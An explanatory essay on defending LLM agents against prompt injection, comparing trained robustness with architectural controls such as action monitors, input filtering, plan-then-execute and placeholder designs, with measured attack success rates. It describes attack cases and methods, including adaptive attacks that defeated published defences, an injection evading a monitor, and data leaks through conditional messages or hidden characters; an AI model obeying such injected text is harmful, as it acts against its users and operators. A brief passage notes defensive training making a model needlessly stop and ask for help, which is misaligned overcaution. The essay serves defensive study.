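# Designing AI systems so that corrupting the model does not change the outcome

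## The idea and its background

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, look up an order, send a message or pay out money. The model cannot run them itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments (refund, order 7731, 120 dollars). Ordinary code around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

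Much of what an AI agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written, such as web pages, incoming mail and uploaded documents. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in this content to make the model act against the user's or operator's intent. A successful attack produces a corrupted model, whose output serves the attacker and, in the worst case, could be anything the model is able to output. Developers can train the model to resist these attacks. They can also assume that the training will sometimes fail, and build the surrounding system so that a corrupted model changes little or nothing about what happens.

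In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints about damaged goods, and a clerk asks it to settle the complaint on one order. In a message, the buyer claims that the item cost 480 dollars and gives a new bank account for the refund. The order record, which the shop's own checkout code wrote, shows a price of 120 dollars and the account the buyer paid from. An agent that reads both and then fills in the arguments of a payment tool may well get the refund right, but nothing in its design ensures that it does. A lie about the price could be enough to mislead it, even if the message contains nothing that looks like a command.

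### Why the model has no firm boundary

A model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the buyer's message are all part of that sequence, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that "data" and "instructions" are not separate at this level. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, the model may treat that line just as it treats the recruiter's own request.

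Database programmers had a problem that looks the same. Programs query a database in a language called SQL, and carelessly written programs build the query by pasting a visitor's input into it. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders with the condition `email = '...'` and puts whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the rest of the input becomes part of the query. The condition now holds for every row, so the database returns every customer's orders. The solution was the parameterised query, which the program sends with a gap where the visitor's text will go. The database parses the query and fixes its structure before inserting the text as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become an instruction.

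Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list SQL injection in a table with buffer overflows (input that overruns its place in memory and takes control of the program) and malicious scripts in web pages. In each case, one channel carried both control and data, and they argue that attempts to recognise bad input gave way to structural changes. The last row of the table is prompt injection, with its cure listed as "open". They explain that SQL has a grammar a parser can use to separate control from data, while natural language has none that would serve, since an order and a quotation of an order are made of the same words. David C draws on much the same facts but thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent cure, and there may never be one.

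Can the point be made rigorous? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried. A model begins by turning each token into a vector, and the same token gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Now let an ideal observer look at one of the model's internal representations and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The smallest error rate the observer can achieve is

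P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves an error above zero. For the raw token vectors the overlap is certain, since words like "you" and "write" occur in instructions and data alike. Deeper in the network each vector also carries information about its surroundings, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. They add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify the model's behaviour across the unlimited number of ways to encode one message.

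This result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Under the stated assumptions, it rules out a guarantee from inside the model, but it does not establish how often a well-trained model would fail, which might be very rarely. Pant and colleagues also state that the theorem does not cover systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides whether a tool runs.

### Two kinds of claim

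Write u for the user's request, d for the untrusted content, y for the model's output and B for the set of outputs that serve the attacker. Model-level robustness is the model's own tendency, produced by training or prompting, to ignore an attack. It supports a claim of this form:

Pr[ y ∈ B, given u and d ] ≤ ε, for the attacks d under consideration

In words, the probability that the model obeys the attacker is at most some small number ε. An architectural control is a limit that code outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. Write F(y) for the effect on the world once the surrounding code has dealt with y, and A for the set of outcomes that the user's request allows. The architectural claim is then:

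F(y) ∈ A, for every y the model could output

The second claim involves neither a probability nor d. It still holds if a developer swaps in a weaker model or lets the attacker write y by hand. The first claim is only as good as the list of attacks it is based on, and attackers can revise their text against a trained model until something works. Repeated attempts also weaken the first claim. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63%.

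The strength of the architectural claim depends on how many outcomes A contains. If the clerk has already approved a full refund, the code can take the order number from the clerk's request and the price and account from the order record. A then contains only one outcome, a refund of 120 dollars to the old account, so corrupting the model changes nothing. Suppose instead that the shop wants the agent to judge the damage and award anything up to the purchase price. A now contains many outcomes, and an attacker can choose among them. The attacker still can't obtain 480 dollars or send the refund to the new account, but a buyer who deserves 15 dollars for a scratched lid can talk the model into awarding 120. The architecture therefore only limits the harm. Because that limit applies to each order, a shop with ten thousand orders would also want a limit on the total.

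If A holds a single outcome, F is constant and nothing the model reads or writes can affect that outcome, so the shop could have left the model out of the decision. In practice, designers therefore split an outcome into parts, fix the parts that trusted records can settle (who gets paid, and the ceiling), and leave the model the parts that need judgement. Most designs also let a task fail. A corrupted model can stall or produce gibberish, which adds "no payment" to A.

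In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared the two kinds of defence in a simulation with thirteen tasks and twelve tools. They varied how often the simulated model followed injected text, from almost never to almost always. Across that range, the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal) rose from 2.2% to 98.2% with only a protective instruction in the prompt, and from 0.5% to 7.7% with a monitor that let through only calls tied to the user's task. They then simulated a fully compromised model, which always obeys and tries every attack in their library, and found that the monitor's result did not depend on the model's susceptibility. This follows from the set-up, because the monitor never consults the model, so the simulation illustrates the architectural claim more than it tests it.

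The compromised model still got some unauthorised effect past the monitor in 23.1% of episodes, always through actions the policy allowed. For example, it could write a false report to a permitted file or put a phishing link in a permitted email. Average harm was 0.69 out of 10 on the researchers' own scale, which scores the tool used and not the content, so a false report counts as a 3 however much someone relies on it. A was too wide, and how much that matters depends on what the file is for.

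The words "for every y" cover only the model. The claim holds only if the surrounding code does what its designers think it does, and the parts that must work correctly for this make up the trusted base. Aljumaily and colleagues include the monitor, its policy, the tools, the code that tracks untrusted data and the channel through which people give approval. Their threat model excludes attacks on any of these, as well as covert channels and denial of service. In the refund case, the trusted base includes the order record, because a buyer who can edit the recorded price doesn't need to corrupt the model. Narisetty and colleagues point to a more vulnerable part, the marks that record who wrote what. Most systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted, so if someone tricks a user into pasting in a stranger's text, those marks are wrong from the start.

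### Older roots

These ideas predate language models. Narisetty and colleagues adopt design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work, including least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from honest mistakes as much as from attacks. For example, a refund assistant does not need a tool that changes customers' bank details, so it should not have one.

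The reference monitor is a little older. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might run a hostile program on it. His panel proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, every access had to go through it, and it had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system the panel examined had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for such complete analysis and testing. An agent's action monitor, the code that allows or blocks each proposed tool call, applies the same idea.

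Anderson also had a low opinion of testing security by attack. "Tiger teams" had attacked standard commercial systems, and others with supposed security modifications, to show their weaknesses, and every known attempt had succeeded. If one had failed, he argued, the only conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown. The same caution applies to a low measured ε and to a monitor that nobody has bypassed yet.

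The idea of the confused deputy comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) describes in *The Confused Deputy* how the company's compiler, the program that translates users' code, collected usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

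The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to keep them apart. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the destination file, and can't give it one for the billing file without holding that token. The refund assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because its power to pay comes from the shop and the account number comes from the buyer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no equivalent fix inside the model. If he is right, designers should assume that an injection could, at worst, do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

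### The employee who will sometimes be deceived

Companies have long relied on confusable deputies, because employees can be deceived. OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an AI agent to a customer support worker who can grant refunds and gift cards. Customers lie to this worker, and some make threats. The employer sets rules but expects some of the lies to work anyway, so it uses deterministic systems to limit how much any one customer can get back. In the terms used above, A has many members, because a persuasive customer can obtain any refund below the cap.

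OpenAI looks at people because the injections it sees have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of staff by plausible stories. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email to OpenAI that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring. It worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. To stop such a message, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context to do so. OpenAI still uses training, and says most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, code checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The post gives no failure rate for either layer, so it is better evidence of how a large developer thinks about the problem than of how well the approach works.

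Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set a stricter standard than a cap. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. At a minimum, the agent loses access to tools that could damage the system or leak its data. Its output must also not cause harm later, for instance through a link that sends private information to whoever runs the site. They offer six design patterns for meeting this standard. They think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current models can give reliable guarantees, so their agents cannot do arbitrary tasks.

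The principle is awkward for the refund assistant because the shop wants the buyer's message to affect the outcome, since the report of damage is the reason to pay. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes the more modest rule of preferring deterministic controls wherever designers can express the security property outside the model. Its examples include transaction limits and minimal tool permissions. The price and the payee easily meet this condition because both are in the order record, but the shop has no record of whether the goods arrived broken.

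## What training the model to resist can promise

The refund assistant has no record of the damage, so it has to rely on the buyer's account to judge it. Within the range of awards the shop allows, only model-level robustness protects that judgment. Developers have several ways to lower ε, their claimed limit on an attack's chance of success, and some publish measurements of it.

### How developers produce resistance

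The easiest methods change the model's input and leave its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as they are. With spotlighting, the developer marks the text to show where it came from and tells the model which parts to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the model reads the request last. Both methods rely on the model to follow the developer's directions over the attacker's, which it may not do.

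A developer can instead train the model on a ranking of sources, in which the operator outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. The training examples reward the model for following the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The ranking is then a learned tendency in the model's weights. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of this approach on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in which unmodified existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks where 1 means every attack works. Some designs also add a priority signal to each token's vector. This gives the network information about authorship that the raw vectors lack, but training still has to teach it to act on that information.

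Other methods fine-tune the model on attacked examples. StruQ uses reserved delimiters to separate the request from the data, and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that does the user's task and one that follows the injected instruction, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

Defensive training can go too far and make a model stop following useful directions along with hostile ones. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password change that needs a verification code, which the agent can fetch with its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to finish without help. More training can also damage unrelated skills. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled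 the training steps of SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, on Nvidia's Nemotron model, attack success fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

Their own method is self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model first solves simulated tasks with no attack present, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each possible next token. A second copy then reads the same task, sometimes with an injection in a tool's output, and training pulls its probabilities towards the recorded ones. The quantity to minimise is

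L(θ) = E_τ Σ_i D_KL( q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h′_i) )

where θ stands for the second copy's weights, τ is a recorded task run, i is a position in it, q_i is the frozen copy's distribution over the next token, p_θ is the second copy's distribution, and h′_i is the text the second copy has read so far, with or without the injection. D_KL is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they diverge. The second copy thus learns to behave as the original would have behaved if the attacker had written nothing.

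Dhouib and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections planted in the data that tools return. On Google's Gemma-4-12B, the attack success rate fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the task completion rate without attacks fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++ was about as resistant, but its completion rate was only 77.3%.

None of this gives a bound, because the E in the formula is an average over recorded runs, with injections that the model itself wrote. A small average does not limit what happens with a text unlike any in the sample, and an attacker is looking for such a text. Training on rankings or on preferred responses has the same gap. Measurements inside the network are consistent with this. At the layer where injections had the most effect, self-distillation roughly halved the relative change they caused, from 0.45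 to 0.23, which still leaves the attacker some influence.

Dhouib and colleagues limit their claims to static attacks, meaning attacks that have not been adapted to the defended model. They also tried a program that optimises injections, but in most configurations it never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. They refuse to count this as evidence of robustness, much as Anderson refused to treat a failed break-in as evidence of security.

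### Attacks revised against the defence

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to extract harmful content. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tries texts against the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better texts. They ran this loop using gradients (calculations of how small changes in the input would alter the output), reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the best candidates, and a competition among more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

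Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the researchers' attacks. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, another successor to SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also attacked four detectors, which are separate models that try to flag malicious text before or after the main model handles it. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Detectors are also trained models, so each has its own ε.

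The successful texts rarely looked like attacks. One told the agent that the user's request first required a credential check, which meant inviting an outsider into the company's chat workspace. Another got past MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarise what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The attack text told any system summarising a file to disregard the instructions. When attackers had full knowledge of the defence, attacks of this kind succeeded 95% of the time.

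The 96% figure means that the search eventually found a working text in nearly every case, which is a much weaker result than a stranger's first email having a 96% chance of working. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. A buyer who writes to a shop sees, at most, whether the money arrived. The study therefore refutes the claim that ε is near zero against every attacker, but it was not meant to measure how much effort an attack on a particular product would take.

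He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, used attackers closer to the buyer's position, who see only how the agent behaves. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the success rate of the best attack on each defence, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from how the cases were selected. The static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive figure covers only 40, which the researchers drew from the more vulnerable ones to save computing time.

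He and colleagues think defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, which the attacker can always disguise. They trained a model to reason before each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot edit. The training attacks came from another model, which was rewarded for new strategies as well as for successes. Against six adaptive attacks, with 40 cases each, average success was 2.92% (7 of 240 runs) on one target model and 3.75% (9 of 240) on the other. This is the best evidence here that training can withstand attackers who revise their attacks, but the people who built the defence also chose the attacks. Several of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good when their designers tested them.

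### Repeated attempts

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the report it published with the model, Anthropic gives results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan collected attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models. Anthropic presented the results as charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the values as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. In the transcription by the programmer Simon Willison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.0% at a hundred attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 87.8%. (Narisetty and colleagues place the Claude figures in a coding test, but Anthropic reports that test separately, with much lower rates.)

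If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate at ten is only a little lower, but at a hundred it is far lower. The same shortfall appears in other tests:

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
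| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan competition attacks | 4.7% | 63.0% (100) | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% (200) | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 0.7% | 17.5% (200) | 75% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios in the first row, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the other 63%. The expected rates are then 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would also fit these three numbers, so this one is only an illustration. In any such mixture, the one-attempt average understates the danger in the weak scenarios, where a persistent attacker will nearly always get through. The risk also depends on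 how the attacker distributes the attempts. Someone who sends one message to each of a hundred unrelated agents draws a fresh scenario every time, so the chance of at least one success goes back up to 99%. Anthropic points out that one poisoned web page can reach every agent that reads it.

The last two rows come from the system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. On the same test, Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, failed within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time. So ε is specific to each model, and an organization that switches supplier may increase it tenfold. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a real improvement on one test. The 63.0% for Opus 4.5 can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because both the attacks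 and the number of attempts changed.

Results also vary with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a 0% attack success rate on Anthropic's computer-use test with extended thinking. Anthropic had called that test saturated and promised stronger attacks, so the higher rates for Opus 4.6 may reflect stronger attacks rather than a less resistant model.

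A score of zero can also rest on little data. The 200-attempt percentages in the Opus 4.5 computer-use table are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests only 14 scenarios were tested. With zero failures in 14 scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. By the same calculation, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test.

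### The case for a robust model

An ε of 0.2% is still worth having. Suppose that one in a hundred of the shop's ten thousand buyers makes one attack of this strength. The expected number of successes is 0.2, and each costs the shop at most the price of the goods. Few shops would pay for elaborate controls to prevent that. But if an agent can send out every customer's bank details, even one success may be unacceptable.

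The evidence from Nasr and colleagues is also weaker against current practice than against the defences they tested. MetaSecAlign and similar defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance. They note that research on image classifiers found meaningful robustness only when training kept searching for new attacks, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a process for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. This model can test an injection in a simulator and revise it using the browser agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.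 OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks it finds and repeats the search.

OpenAI published no success rates for this process. It later said that most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because of training, which is encouraging, but this covers only the attacks the company knows about, and a successful theft of data may go unnoticed. OpenAI also expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though it adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. It says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". This is plausible for a browser agent that may click on anything, since the set A of allowed outcomes is enormous.

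Robustness has two further advantages. It needs no policy, so it helps with tasks whose permitted actions nobody listed in advance. It also applies to what the model tells people. For example, the buyer's message could persuade the refund assistant to report a scratched lid as shattered, and the clerk could approve the full 120 dollars because of that report, without any tool call breaking the rules.

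## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

The refund assistant needs a robust model because the model reads the buyer's message. The shop can reduce that need by withholding all or most of the message from the model that fills in the payment. This is input stripping, which means removing some or all of the untrusted content before the deciding model sees it. If s(d) is what remains of the untrusted content d, the deciding model works only from s(d) and the user's request u. The attacker's text cannot affect the decision if s removes all of it, however easily the model is manipulated, but the attacker can still exploit anything s lets through. It also matters a great deal whether ordinary code or another model does the removing.

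### Removal by ordinary code

Code can filter a record by copying only the fields on a list. For a refund, it would copy the price, the order date and the delivery status, and leave out the buyer's message. A list of fields to keep is safer than a list of fields to drop, because code with a drop list would pass the model any field a developer adds later, such as a gift note. Someone also has to check who can write to each field on the list. The order record belongs to the shop, but the buyer typed the delivery name, and that field can hold a whole sentence.

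No wording can make this code pass on more, because it never interprets the text. An attacker can only change the values of listed fields, and only those they can write to. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for web pages. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, a model writes a small rule that takes the Revenue cell from the table whose header mentions Quarter and Q4, ignores all paragraphs, and accepts only digits, commas and full stops. Code then applies the rule to the page, which keeps out sentences, though a hostile page can still supply a false figure. Xiang and colleagues have not measured how well this works, and it fails if the table has a layout the rule doesn't cover.

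Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design for an agent that answers questions about a database, such as how salaries are distributed in one department. A model reads the question and writes a database query, along with a program to analyse and plot the results. Code runs both, and the user gets the chart. No model reads the data, so none can follow an instruction hidden in it, although false entries can still distort the chart. But the model also can't check the results and try again if the query didn't answer the question. The question may also come from an attacker, so the generated program has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs.

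### Removal by another model

A complaint or a news article has no columns to select, so some designs use a model to filter it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, includes a defence in which one model summarises all untrusted content and the model with the tools reads the summary instead of the original. The summariser's prompt tells it not to reproduce long quotations, web addresses from untrusted sources or anything that resembles a directive. The prompt can't guarantee that the summariser will comply, because the summariser also reads the attacker's text. An attacker who corrupts it can write the summary that the model with the tools reads.

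Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states exactly what such a filter would have to achieve. Let σ be the filter, v any text an attacker might send, and parse(·) the instruction that the deciding model finds in a text, with ⊥ meaning that it finds none. The filter works if

parse(σ(v)) = ⊥, for every v

If this condition holds, the agent takes the same steps it would have taken with a model that ignores every injection. But the condition depends on both the filter and the deciding model, and no filter is enough if the deciding model treats every text as an instruction. Dongol concludes that a filter "moves this assumption rather than removing it". If the filter misses an attack with probability ε₁, and the deciding model obeys what gets through with probability ε₂, the attack succeeds with probability ε₁ε₂, provided the two failures are independent. An attacker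 who writes one text to mislead both models will have a higher chance of success.

Filtering by a model also removes things that the task needs. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AGENTSYS*, using GPT-4o-mini on the AgentDojo benchmark. In one version of their system, an isolated model turned each tool's output into a few data fields for the main model. The attack success rate was 2.19%, and the system completed 56.10% of tasks when there was no attack. Another version added a model that first went through every output and deleted anything that looked like an instruction. Attack success fell to 0.18%, but the completion rate fell to 50.85%. Many legitimate documents contain instructions, such as an invoice that says where to send the money.

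### Deciding without reading the results

A designer can also arrange the work so that the deciding model never needs the untrusted text. Five of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose do this (the sixth processes each document separately). The most restrictive is the action selector, in which the model reads the user's request, picks an action from a fixed list, and never receives what the action returns. A shop's chatbot might choose between linking to the customer's last order and opening the password-change page.

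This model receives no text directly from third parties. An attacker could still trick a customer into pasting in a hostile request, which might trigger the wrong action, but only one that the developers had considered safe to offer. The developers have to list every useful action in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this removes most of the benefit of using a language model to search a user's files, since the model was meant to find files from a vague description.

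Their context-minimisation pattern deals with users who are themselves attackers. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The code then deletes the customer's message from the model's input and runs the query. The model writes its reply from the query and its results, without the customer's argument for a discount. The customer still controls what the query searches for, and a free-text search term may contain some of the customer's wording, so the pattern calls for cleaning the query before the model sees it again.

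### Planning before reading

Most assistants have to do something with what they read. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model sees only the user's request and writes down a fixed list of tool calls. The system then carries out the list, and the results can fill in blanks but cannot add, remove or reorder calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two steps:

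```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The recipient's address is in the plan before the model sees the calendar, so no calendar entry can redirect the email. The plan leaves the body blank, and a model fills it in after reading the calendar. Other people can add calendar entries by sending invitations, and an entry could contain an injection. The boss might then receive a false schedule, an insult or a phishing link from the user's own address. If the boss also has an AI agent, the email could contain an injection for that agent.

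The pattern fits the architectural claim from earlier. Write P(u) for the plan, r for the values that fill its blanks and E for the effect of running the plan with those values. The set of possible outcomes is then

A = { E(P(u), r) : r is anything a corrupted model could write }

In the schedule example, A contains every possible email to John Doe and nothing else. The set is huge, but it excludes payments, file deletions and emails to strangers.

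Some plans leave more dangerous arguments to be filled in later. For example, a file assistant may commit in advance to two harmless commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. If an injection can choose the arguments, it can have the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. *CapLite* (2026) addresses this by tying the arguments to values stated in the user's request. The planner also has to be barred from adding state-changing actions after it reads tool results. When *CapLite*'s tests allowed this, 53 attacks succeeded, 0.7% of those tried. They worked where the attacker's goal needed only values already in the request. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe 100 dollars, for instance, an injection might add a second payment of 100 dollars to Joe.

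A plan also protects nothing unless ordinary code enforces it. Dongol describes an agent that looks up the user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The plan never fetches a web page, but the model that writes the summary has access to a tool that does. An injection in the email makes the model fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number in it, which leaks the number to the attacker.

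### Two models and a placeholder

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed that a planning model choose actions without ever seeing untrusted content, which goes instead to a reading model that cannot act. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses this design formally, with a reading model that has no tools and only answers the queries in the plan.

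The planning model often needs to use something the reading model has found, but giving it the reading model's answer could also give it an injection contained in that answer. Placeholders solve this with a third component, the orchestrator, which is ordinary code. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to the address that a colleague gives in her last email.

1. The planning model reads the request and asks the orchestrator to fetch the email.
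2. The orchestrator stores the email under the name `$EMAIL$` and tells the planning model only that `$EMAIL$` now exists.
3. The planning model asks for a run of the reading model on `$EMAIL$`, with the instruction to find an email address and the name `$VAR$` for the result.
4. The orchestrator gives the text to the reading model and stores the answer. The planning model again receives only the name.
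5. The planning model writes a tool call that sends the notes to `$VAR$`.
6. The orchestrator replaces `$VAR$` with the stored address and runs the tool.

The planning model's input never contains any of the email's text, so its choice and order of tools depend only on the request. But the placeholder does not make the address any more trustworthy. If an attacker wrote the email or placed an injection in it, `$VAR$` can hold the attacker's address, and the orchestrator will send the notes there.

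The reading model can also leak data that the plan gives it. Dongol proves this for an agent whose reading model sees an attacker's email alongside the user's private notes. An injection can make the model copy the notes into its answer, which the agent then sends to the attacker without making any call outside the plan. A person who checks drafts before they go out may not notice the leak, because a corrupted model can encode data in characters that don't appear on the screen, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.

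A model that plans without seeing untrusted text is less useful. Xiang and colleagues discuss PFI, a defence that replaces tool results with placeholders, and note that a model may struggle to act on results it cannot see. Some tasks can't be done this way at all, because the next step depends on the hidden text.

### The plan as a program

A list of calls can't express a condition such as "if the meeting has moved, write to everyone". In the code-then-execute pattern, the planning model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, and the program can contain conditions, loops and calls to a reading model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a three-line program for the schedule example. The first line stores today's calendar in a variable, which serves as a placeholder. The second has a model without tools tidy up the contents, and the third emails the result to John Doe,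 whose address was in the program before it read the calendar. An injection in the calendar can still corrupt the output of the second line and let the attacker write the body of the email, as with the simpler plan.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known design of this kind. According to Willison, it converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checks each step's inputs and outputs so that data goes only where it should. Xiang and colleagues add that this plan depends only on the user's task and does not change during execution. When Wen and colleagues tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29.97% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent.

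Dongol shows that a program with conditions can leak private data even when every message it sends is a harmless constant. Suppose the program asks the reading model a question, then sends 1 to an outsider if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A check on what each message contains will pass both. But if the reading model can see the user's notes, an attacker who can't add to the program can still inject an instruction to answer yes only when the notes mention a certain name. This controls which message the program sends, so the outsider learns whether the name appears.

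### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

Advance planning seems hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally takes a screenshot, uses it to choose a click or some typing, and repeats. Each screenshot may contain text written by strangers, but a planning model that receives no screenshots lacks even basic information, such as whether a browser is open.

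Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got this to work, with a method called NOVA that they built on CaMeL. A planning model receives a one-sentence task and writes the whole program at once. At run time, the program repeats a cycle of three steps:

- It asks a reading model to describe the screen or to list the elements on it.
- It compares that description with a guess written in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes one branch or another depending on the result.
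- It asks the reading model for the coordinates of something, such as the site's search box, and clicks there.

The planner has to anticipate every situation. For a task on a drug information website, one program checks whether the screen shows a website, an empty browser tab or the desktop, and has instructions for each. NOVA's programs average 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data, average 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. About half of a NOVA program is fallback code that goes unused in a given run.

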